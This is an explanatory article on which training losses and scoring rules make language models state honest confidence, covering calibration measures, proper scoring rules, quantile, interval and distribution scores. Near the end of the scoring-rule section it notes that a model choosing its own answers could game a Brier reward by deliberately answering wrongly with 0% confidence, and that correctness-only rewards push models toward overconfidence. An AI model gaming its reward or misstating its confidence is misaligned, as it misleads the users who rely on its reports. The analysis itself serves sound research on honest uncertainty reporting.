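# Which training losses make language models report their true uncertainty

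## What it means for a model to report its uncertainty honestly

A language model, a computer program that writes text, can give an answer along with a statement of how much to trust it, such as "Canberra, 95% sure". This report of the model's uncertainty can be a single probability, a quantile, an interval around a number, or a ranking of several possible answers. People use such reports to decide which answers to check and which to act on, so a stated 95% should mean something different from a stated 60%.

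Developers can train a model to produce these reports by scoring each one once they have the right answer, then using an algorithm to make high-scoring reports more likely. The model learns to report different numbers depending on the scoring rule. Some rules give the true probability the best score on average, while others favor a number that is more or less extreme than the true probability. The standard reward for training models to reason gives every number the same score.

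### How a model gets its probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted in stages during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into pre-training, which gives the model a broad base of information, and post-training, which refines it for use.

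Pre-training raises the probability that the model gives to each token that actually came next, across billions or trillions of examples. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity being maximised as the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens) over all positions in the text. A position contributes −0.69 to the sum if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and −4.61 if it gave 0.01, so the objective heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to the token that occurs.

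Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same objective to curated pairs of instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a score (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-reward responses more probable. The reward may come from human preferences between responses or from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the reference solution. Researchers call training with automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

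Pre-training on its own tends to produce probabilities that match frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer across a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the favourite on those questions would lower the training loss, so a model that has already made the easy improvements should have no such gap. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. If multiplying the probabilities of all the more likely responses by some factor would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum.

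The evidence fits the theory fairly well. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but diverged from it afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations across four model families. Nearly all the base models (those with pre-training only) were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. This loss is consistent with the theory, because a model can easily shift probability towards or away from an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach.

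The objective rewards a model for predicting what comes next in a document. On a multiple-choice question where the correct letter comes next, that amounts to predicting the truth. But if the fine-tuning responses contain phrases like "I'm 90% sure", imitating them teaches the model how often writers of such responses put down 90%, which may have little to do with how often the model itself is right.

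### Three places to look

The probabilities of the tokens in a model's answer give one measure of its uncertainty. Multiplying them would penalise long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. But the model's probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had produced the answer.

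Measuring agreement between samples avoids the problem of wording. The researcher asks the model the same question several times and counts how often the most common answer appears. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) scores 6 matching answers out of 10 as 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question and used another language model to group the wordier ones by meaning. However, this method requires many runs, and a model that has absorbed a common misconception will consistently give the same wrong answer.

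The third reading is the confidence number that the model writes down. Ordinary users see only this one, and most of the rewards in later sections act on it. It consists of tokens like any others, and nothing in how a language model is built ties it to the other two readings. Even so, it looked surprisingly well calibrated in an early test. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked the ChatGPT model of the time trivia questions and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.068 for stated numbers, compared with 0.140 for agreement among ten samples.

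More recent measurements are less favorable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three formats and found that the results barely correlated. On a scale of 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses gave a confidence of 90 or more. The researchers also let the models choose between answering, for +1 point if right and −2 if wrong, and passing for 0. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, so a model should answer. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more. In those cases, at least one of the two reports must have been wrong, and asking in a third way would not show which.

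### Success probability and stated confidence

A model reports its uncertainty honestly when its stated confidence, q, equals its success probability, p. Here p is the probability, given the information available to the model, that a grader will mark its answer correct, and q is the number the model states for p. This definition leaves open whether a model has beliefs in any richer sense, a harder question discussed near the end.

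Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain even when a question has a fixed answer. This would give p a meaning for a question such as the capital of Australia, where the grade is settled once the model has written "Canberra". The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the objective probability at that point is 0 or 1.

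The familiar kind of uncertainty comes from missing information. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. The true date is in autumn. A predictor that knew only the season would have about a 1 in 90 chance of naming the right day, so an honest confidence would be about 1%, even though the birthday has been fixed for decades.

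Limited computation is a less obvious source of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (2016) distinguishes empirical uncertainty, about how the world is, from logical uncertainty, about what a known computation will output. For example, the definition of pi fixes its thousandth decimal digit, but someone who has not done the calculation can do no better than give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Much of a model's uncertainty about mathematics problems is logical.

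So p depends on what the model has written so far. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a particular response is correct from the chance that the model, asked afresh, answers the question correctly. A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten has a success probability of 0.6 before it begins. By the end of a run, it may have checked its result and have good grounds for 0.9, or it may have got lost and have grounds for 0.2. A confidence written before the answer should match the 0.6, while one written after it should match the chance that this particular response is correct.

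A single probability also combines different reasons for doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more data or computation could supply. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that agents should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and search when a fact is missing. A stated 50% can be honest and still leave the user unsure whether to clarify the request or look for more information.

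### Calibration and discrimination

No one can observe p for a single question, since the grader returns only right or wrong. Researchers therefore judge reports over many questions, and their choice of measure matters a good deal.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly, and gets 45 right. It has a 50% chance on each of 50 hard ones, and gets 25 right. If the model states 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers given that confidence are correct. But 70% is too low for each easy question and too high for each hard one, and it doesn't help a user tell them apart. The model would be both calibrated and honest if it stated 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones.

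Three common measures treat these reports differently.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Both ways of reporting have an ECE of 0, the best possible score.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). Pairing each of the 70 correct answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. If the model always says 70%, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random numbers. With honest reports, the correct answer has higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs. Another 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850 pairs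 are ties, which count as 425. AUROC is therefore 1,550 / 2,100, or about 0.74.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), averaged over answers. Lower is better. Always reporting 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the 70 correct answers and 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the 30 wrong ones, for an average of 0.21. The honest reports average 0.17.

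Adding two further habits, one that overstates everything by ten points and one that claims certainty throughout, gives this comparison:

| Stated on easy questions | Stated on hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

ECE cannot distinguish the first row from the second, and AUROC cannot distinguish the second from the third. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that always predicting the overall accuracy brings ECE to zero, and that inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. Only the Brier score ranks the honest row above all the others. It also ranks the overconfident but informative third row above the calibrated but useless first.

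A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution grows as the reports separate likely successes from likely failures. In the example, the accuracy term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Always saying 70% has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.21. The honest reports also have no calibration error, but their resolution is 0.04, so they score 0.17.

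Real models can produce results close to the first row. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every kind of reading, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 and agreement between samples had 0.068, so stated confidence looked twice as good. But the models had answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and most stated confidences were close to 28%. Their resolution was 0.032, half the 0.064 of agreement. Agreement also had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have picked the worse signal. Always stating 28% would have given a Brier score of about 0.20.

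### A reward that ignores the report

The standard reward for training models to reason is simpler than any of these measures. Damani and colleagues write it as 1 if the model's answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Stated confidence does not appear in it. If the success probability is p and the model states q, the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

whatever q is. All four rows of the table earn an average of 0.70. An "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess never does worse than admitting ignorance.

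The training update also doesn't depend on stated confidence. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Two responses in a group that give the same wrong answer, one at 55% confidence and the other at 99%, get the same reward and so the same adjustment. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that nothing in this objective specifically discourages confident errors.

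A reward that ignores the stated confidence q gives the model no reason to exaggerate q. But the same weights produce both the answer and q, so training on answers can also change q, and nothing in the reward corrects the change. Damani and colleagues found that q tends to end up too high.

To get honest reports out of training, then, the reward has to depend on q, and it has to do so in the right way. Write S(q, 1) for the reward when the model states q and is correct, and S(q, 0) for the reward when it states q and is wrong. The expected reward is

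p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule S is strictly proper if, for every p, reporting q = p gives a higher expected score than any other q. We can also ask which report maximizes the expected score when the model reports an interval, a quantile or a ranking, with a different S and a different notion of the true value. The question is harder when the model also chooses the answer, because it can then change p as well as q, and it might raise its expected score by giving a deliberately bad answer with an honest low confidence.

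## Scoring rules that make the honest probability the best report

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a way to score weather forecasts so that a forecaster could gain nothing by reporting a probability other than his best estimate. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first taking up this problem and John McCarthy with first clearly stating the general condition, in 1956.

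Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, whatever p is, no report has a better expected score than the honest one, q = p. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, which rules out ties such as the one between all reports under the correctness-only reward. Training needs a strictly proper rule because, when reports tie, the score does not push the model toward the honest one.

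### Deriving the honest optimum

The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right doesn't contain q, so the model can't reduce it by changing its report. The first term is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else.

The log score, written as a loss, is −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q works out to

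(q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. Unlike the Brier loss, this loss has no upper limit, and a model that states 100% and is wrong incurs an infinite loss.

The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector (q, 1 − q). The reward is q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a correct answer and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. The expected reward is proportional to the cosine of the angle between (q, 1 − q) and (p, 1 − p), which is largest when q = p.

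A simpler idea is to charge the model the plain distance between its confidence and the outcome. This absolute error is 1 − q for a correct answer and q for a wrong one, with an expected value of

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

That expected loss is a straight line in q. It slopes down if p is above one half, so the best report is 1, and slopes up if p is below one half, so the best report is 0. The table gives the expected losses for an answer with a success probability of 0.7, with the spherical score subtracted from 1 to turn it into a loss.

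| Stated confidence | Brier | Log | Spherical | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the model does best by claiming certainty.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger example of the problem with absolute error. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each color a probability of 1/3 is off by 2/3 on the color drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A person who gives all three colors a probability of 0 is off by a total of 1. By absolute error, the second person is more accurate whichever ball is drawn, even though one of the colors is certain to be drawn.

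On a single answer, absolute error is the square root of the Brier loss, so a developer who takes the root of each loss before averaging, perhaps to return to the scale of probabilities, removes the incentive to report honestly. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report. Rescaling by a quantity that varies with the outcomes can change it. Meteorologists often convert scores into "skill scores", which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecaster would make. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting shrinks as the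 number of forecasts grows.

### A linear rule presented as strictly proper

An improper scoring rule can be hard to spot. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had language models play a 50-round quiz in which they stated their confidence in each answer and earned or lost points. They compared two scoring rules and described both as strictly proper.

The description fits the first rule, which gives log₂(kq) for a correct answer and log₂(k(1 − q)/(k − 1)) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options and q is the stated confidence. The terms in k only add a constant for each outcome, so this is the log score shifted so that a pure guess scores zero. With four options and the researchers' multiplier of 30, an answer given with 90% confidence scores 55 points if correct and loses 87 if wrong, while one given with 99% confidence scores 60 or loses 187.

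The second rule pays q − 1/k for a correct answer and −(q − 1/k) for a wrong one. The expected score is

p(q − 1/k) − (1 − p)(q − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(q − 1/k),

which is linear in q. With four options and a success probability of 0.7, the honest report earns 0.18, while 0.99, the highest confidence the game allows, earns about 0.30. At a success probability of 0.4, honesty earns −0.03 and the lowest allowed report, 0.25, earns 0. The rule is therefore not proper at all. It is absolute error with the sign reversed and a constant added for each outcome.

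The experiment nevertheless found little difference between the two. The log rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, but the average gap in ECE was only 0.011, within the noise. Fang and colleagues conclude that other teams can use whichever rule is easier to implement. That would be bad advice for training, because an algorithm that maximized the linear score would push every report towards the top or the bottom of the scale. The experiment did not test this, because it changed no weights. The models read a transcript of the game before each new question. Besides the points, the transcript listed the correct answers, the model's running accuracy, its average confidence and a label such as "overconfident". A model can use that information to lower its reported confidence whatever the points were.

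### One curve behind every proper rule

The proofs for the Brier, log and spherical scores look unrelated, but all three rules come from a single construction, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971 and Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous. Take a convex function G, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, so that every tangent lies on or below the curve. Write G′(q) for its slope at q, and let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then the reward

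S(q, a) = G(q) + G′(q)(a − q)

is proper, and it is strictly proper if G has no straight stretches.

The score for a report of q is the height of the tangent to the curve at q, measured at 0 or 1 depending on the outcome. The tangent is a straight line and the outcome averages p, so the expected score is the tangent's height at p. If the report is p, that height is G(p). The tangent at any other point passes below the curve at p, so a dishonest report has a lower expected score.

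For the Brier score, let G(q) = q² − q, which has slope 2q − 1. This gives

S(q, 1) = q² − q + (2q − 1)(1 − q) = −(1 − q)²

S(q, 0) = q² − q − (2q − 1)q = −q²,

the Brier loss with a minus sign. At p = 0.7 the curve's height is −0.21. The tangent at 0.9 has a height of −0.09 there and a slope of 0.8, so at 0.7 its height is −0.09 − 0.16 = −0.25. Both numbers match the table. The log score comes from G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and the spherical score from G(q) = √(q² + (1 − q)²). The straight line G(q) = q gives back the correctness-only reward, with the same tangent for every report.

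Conversely, every proper rule for a yes/no outcome can be built this way from a convex function G, apart from rules that assign infinite losses in odd places. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in p, and the maximum of a collection of straight lines is always convex. Under a proper rule, the honest report achieves that maximum at every p, so the maximum, as a function of p, serves as G.

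Differentiating the formula gives a quick test for a proposed reward. As q rises, the reward for a correct answer must rise at a rate of (1 − q)G″(q), and the reward for a wrong answer must fall at a rate of qG″(q), where G″ is the second derivative of G. At 80% confidence, a small increase in q should lower the reward for a wrong answer four times as much as it raises the reward for a correct one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) builds training rewards from these two rates. The linear rule in *REHEARSE* makes the two rates equal at every confidence, which is right only at 50%.

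### Which errors cost the most

There are infinitely many convex curves, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules. Mark Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) gives a practical way to tell them apart by treating a probability as something people use to make decisions.

Levinstein illustrates it with Alice, who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She loses 1 if she carries it in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if she leaves it at home and it rains, and nothing if she leaves it at home on a dry day. If the probability of rain is x, her expected loss is 2 − x if she carries it and 4x if she leaves it, so she should carry it when x is above 2/5. Compared with the better choice, she loses 2 more by carrying it on a dry day and 3 more by leaving it at home on a rainy one. Scaled to add up to 1, these extra losses are 2/5 and 3/5.

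The same holds for any choice between acting and not acting. If the threshold for acting is t, the loss is t for acting wrongly and 1 − t for wrongly failing to act, up to a scale factor for the stakes. We could score Alice's probability by the loss it leads to in this one decision. That score is proper but not strictly proper, because she takes an umbrella at both 0.5 and 0.95 and so gets the same score for either report.

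Schervish's theorem combines the decisions at all thresholds, with a weight w(t) for each:

loss if correct = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = q to 1

loss if wrong = ∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to q.

Under some technical conditions, every proper rule has this form up to constants. The rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds has positive weight. If G is smooth, the weight w(t) is G″(t). The same mixture can also be used to design rewards with thresholds, which a later section covers.

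Suppose a model states 90% for an answer with a success probability of 0.7. The overstatement harms only users whose threshold t for relying on an answer is between 0.7 and 0.9, because all others make the same choice they would have made if the model had stated 70%. The harmed users rely on the answer when they shouldn't, and lose an extra t − 0.7 on average. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, so the total harm is the integral of 2(t − 0.7) from 0.7 to 0.9. This equals 0.04, the difference between 0.25 and 0.21 in the table.

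The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 101 at t = 0.99. The spherical score's weight instead falls from 2.8 at t = 0.5 to 1 at either end. Overstating 50% as 59% and overstating 90% as 99% each add 0.0081 to the expected Brier loss. Under the log score, the second error adds almost nine times as much expected loss as the first.

The best weighting depends on how people will use the reports to make decisions. In one of Levinstein's examples, a homeowner would buy quite different insurance at a 1% risk of fire than at a 0.01% risk, so differences between small probabilities matter and the log score is a reasonable fit. In another, picnic plans change somewhere around a 50% chance of rain, which suits the spherical score. If users of a medical assistant act only on near-certain answers, its score should put heavy weight on probabilities near 1.

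The choice of proper scoring rule can change the results a great deal. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people on their forecasts for the same 21 questions about world events. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15. One forecaster came third under the Brier score but last under the log score, because some of their extreme forecasts turned out wrong. Ten people are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but Waghmare and Ziegel observe that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A language model that can't match p on every question is also an imperfect forecaster, so the choice of rule affects which of its errors training removes.

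Strict properness also doesn't determine how much worse a dishonest report scores. Merkle and Steyvers construct a strictly proper rule with nearly all its weight around a threshold of 0.25. A forecaster who always says 50% gets practically the same score under this rule as one who always says 85%. Training a model on it would do very little to push the model toward one number over the other.

### Next-token training as a log score

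The log score works for any number of outcomes. It is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning maximize this score for each token by minimizing its negative, the cross-entropy loss. Next-token training therefore uses a strictly proper rule, in which the report is the model's whole distribution over the next token.

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains why the logarithmic score became standard. It is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability assigned to the observed outcome. With only two outcomes, every scoring rule meets this condition, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. The Brier and spherical scores need the probabilities of all the alternatives, and nobody can list every possible text.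 Shao and colleagues solved this problem by scoring each token separately, because a vocabulary is small enough to sum over.

In tests on translation and summarization, models trained from scratch learned fastest and performed best with the log score, and the Brier score came last. The order changed when the tests fine-tuned models already trained on the log score. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on the Brier score raised its English-to-German BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 25.4 to 29.2. Fine-tuning a smaller translation model on the Brier score improved its Brier score but made its log score much worse, although both rules have the same optimum. These experiments measured text quality, so they don't show which rule produces more honest probabilities.

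Developers sometimes want a model to hold back a little probability from the correct token, but bounded rules such as the Brier and spherical scores barely penalize a model that doesn't. For example, the target might be 0.901 on the correct token and 0.001 on each of 99 others. If the model instead puts all its probability on the correct token, its expected log score falls to minus infinity, while its expected Brier score drops only from 0.812 to 0.802 and its spherical score from 0.9011 to 0.9010.

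Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule for next-token probabilities, but not for the confidence a model states in its answer. It scores the probability the model gives to the next token in a reference text, while stated confidence concerns the model's own answer, which may differ from the reference. Kim and Kang therefore insist that any comparison of confidence scores use the same answer, the model's own, for every score and for the correctness label.

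Even a developer who labels the model's own answers can end up with misleading confidence numbers. Suppose the fine-tuning data has "100" in the confidence slot after each correct answer and "0" after each wrong one. For questions the model answers correctly 70% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "100" a probability of 0.7. Those token probabilities are accurate, but the program samples only one token, so users see "100" about 70% of the time and "0" otherwise.

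One way around the problem is to use the model's probabilities instead of the number it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a version that averages the confidences given by each possible digit after the decimal point, weighted by the model's probability for that digit. *ConfTuner* (2025) changes the loss to the average Brier loss over the numbers the model could write, weighted by the model's probability of writing each. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available number closest to p, the true probability that its answer is correct. If p is 0.7, for example, the model would write "70" every time.

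A correctness-only reward is neutral towards a confidence number written next to the answer, but it favors overconfidence when a model picks from a list of options and its probability for each option serves as the report. Suppose option A is correct with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3. A model that picks A with probability r earns an average reward of 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts for this reason that training with this reward produces overconfident models.

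The remedy is to subtract the probability of the chosen option from the reward. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, treats the reward as a fixed number and increases the log-probability of the chosen option in proportion to it. Averaged over the options that the model might pick, the update is

Σ (outcome − probability) × gradient of the probability,

where the outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. This is the step that reduces half the Brier score, summed over the options. *SanSi* (2026) trained a decision model this way and compared it with supervised training in three pairs of runs. ECE was lower with the reward each time, by 0.006, 0.029 and 0.015, and accuracy stayed within a percentage point. When developers know the correct option, though, they can simply apply a scoring rule to the full list of probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* takes this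 route, since it reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling. The reward is more useful when developers learn only whether the chosen option was right.

### What the proofs assume

These results assume that the model maximizes its expected score. Other goals can favor other reports. If a developer gave a prize for any Brier loss below 0.05, an honest report of 0.7 would never win, because its loss is 0.09 even when the answer is correct. A report of 0.9 would win 70% of the time. Training may also stop well short of the optimum.

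The labels must also be correct. Suppose a grader rejects one in ten correct answers, perhaps because of unusual formatting, and never accepts a wrong one. An answer that is true with probability 0.9 then passes with probability 0.81, so a strictly proper rule gives the best expected score for reporting 0.81. That report is an honest forecast of the grade, but it understates the chance that the answer is true.

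Finally, the report must not affect the outcome. Levinstein states this assumption explicitly, noting that believing a coin will land heads does not make it do so. It can fail when people act on published forecasts. The proofs also assume that the answer is fixed. The expected Brier reward for an honest report is p² − p, which is −0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0 at p = 0, so a model that chooses its own answers can score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence than by making a good attempt.

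## Losses for quantiles, intervals and whole numeric distributions

Marking answers right or wrong doesn't suit every question. Suppose someone asks a model how large the shortfall in the world's silver supply will be in 2025, and the answer turns out to be 117.6 million ounces. Forecasts of 115 and 40 million are both wrong, but 115 is much more useful. Any forecast has only a tiny chance of matching the exact figure, so reporting that chance gives the user almost no information. The user needs to know how far off the forecast might be, which a model can report with a quantile, an interval or a whole distribution.

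### The pinball loss

A quantile is a number that the outcome has a chosen probability of being at or below. If a repair has a 90% chance of costing at most $300, then $300 is the 0.9-quantile of its cost. The 0.5-quantile is the median.

The pinball loss charges for the distance between the reported number r and the outcome y, at a different rate on each side. For the quantile at level τ it is

τ(y − r) if the outcome is above the report

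(1 − τ)(r − y) if the outcome is at or below it.

At τ = 0.9, reporting $10 too little costs 9 and reporting $10 too much costs 1, so it pays to report a high number. To find out how high, write F(r) for the probability that the outcome is at most r, and raise the report slightly. If the outcome is above the report, the loss falls at a rate of τ. Otherwise it rises at a rate of 1 − τ. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

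(1 − τ)F(r) − τ(1 − F(r)) = F(r) − τ.

As r increases, the expected loss falls while F(r) is below τ and rises once F(r) is above it, so the τ-quantile is the report that minimizes the expected loss.

For example, say a used bicycle will sell for $100, $200 or $300 with probability 0.3 each, or for $800 with probability 0.1. The expected losses are:

| Reported price | Pinball loss at τ = 0.5 | Pinball loss at τ = 0.8 |
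|---|---|---|
| $100 | 80 | 128 |
| $200 | 60 | 78 |
| $300 | 70 | 58 |
| $800 | 270 | 108 |

The probability of selling for at most $200 is 0.6, and for at most $300 it is 0.9. The median is therefore $200 and the 0.8-quantile is $300. These are also the reports with the lowest losses. If the top price were $8,000 instead of $800, the mean would rise from $260 to $980, but neither quantile would change.

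At τ = 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so both reward reporting the median. Absolute error failed as a score for probabilities in the previous section because the median of an outcome coded as 0 or 1 is itself 0 or 1, whatever the probability of a 1.

Gneiting and Raftery prove that the pinball loss stays proper if one first applies any increasing function to both the report and the outcome. The 0.9-quantile of the logarithm of a price is the logarithm of the price's 0.9-quantile, so a developer can score relative errors instead of dollar errors without changing the honest answer. This doesn't work for means, because the mean of the logarithm is generally not the logarithm of the mean.

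### From two quantiles to an interval

Rewarding a model whenever the outcome falls inside its interval doesn't encourage accurate 90% intervals, because the reward doesn't penalize width. As Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*, an interval from minus infinity to infinity never misses. It therefore always earns at least as much reward as any other interval. Aiming for an average coverage of exactly 90% doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can reach that average by mixing enormous intervals with tiny ones, as a later section explains.

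The pinball loss supplies the missing price. Let α be the probability that the interval may miss, so α = 0.1 for a 90% interval. Score the lower end l as a quantile at level α/2 and the upper end u as a quantile at level 1 − α/2. When the outcome lies inside, the two losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l). Multiplying the total by 2/α gives the interval score:

width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval misses the outcome.

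For a 90% interval, each unit by which the answer falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. On the silver question, an interval of 110 to 115 would miss by 2.6 and score 5 + 20 × 2.6 = 57. An interval of 90 to 130 would contain the answer and score 40, which is its width. An interval of 0 to 1,000 would also contain the answer, but it would score 1,000.

Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome lies above the interval. This lowers the expected loss until the chance of an outcome above the interval falls to 1 in 20. The same holds at the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side. Statisticians call this the equal-tailed interval.

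For a lopsided distribution, a user might prefer the shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that for the kinds of distribution that come up in practice, no loss has its lowest expected value at exactly the shortest interval, or at exactly the set of all intervals with 90% coverage. If the developer fixes the interval's length in advance, rewarding the model only when the interval contains the outcome works, because the model does best by placing the interval where the outcome is most likely to fall.

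### Scoring the whole distribution

A model can also report the entire distribution, for instance as a probability for each range of values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) turns this into a collection of yes/no forecasts. For every threshold x, the report implies a probability F(x) that the outcome will be at most x. The CRPS adds up the Brier losses of all these forecasts:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − a(x))² dx,

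where a(x) is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise.

The same number comes from averaging pinball losses. At a threshold x below the outcome, the Brier loss is F(x)², which equals the integral of 2τ over levels τ from 0 to F(x). These are the levels whose reported quantile r(τ) is at or below x. Each level therefore contributes 2τ at every threshold between its quantile and the outcome, for a total of 2τ(y − r(τ)). That is twice its pinball loss. Thresholds above the outcome give 2(1 − τ)(r(τ) − y) by the same reasoning, so

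CRPS = 2 × the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1.

Gneiting and Raftery give a third form of the CRPS that needs only samples. It is the average distance from a forecast sample to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent forecast samples. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median rather than reporting its true uncertainty.

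Other plausible scores do reward forecasters for understating their uncertainty. The predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians have used to compare models, adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster minimizes it by reporting the true mean with zero variance. The next section explains why variance is harder to elicit than a quantile.

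The log score also extends to numeric forecasts, using the probability density at the outcome, but it gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. If the outcomes can take only certain values, it rewards narrow spikes of very high density at those values, a problem that appeared in a 2005 forecasting challenge.

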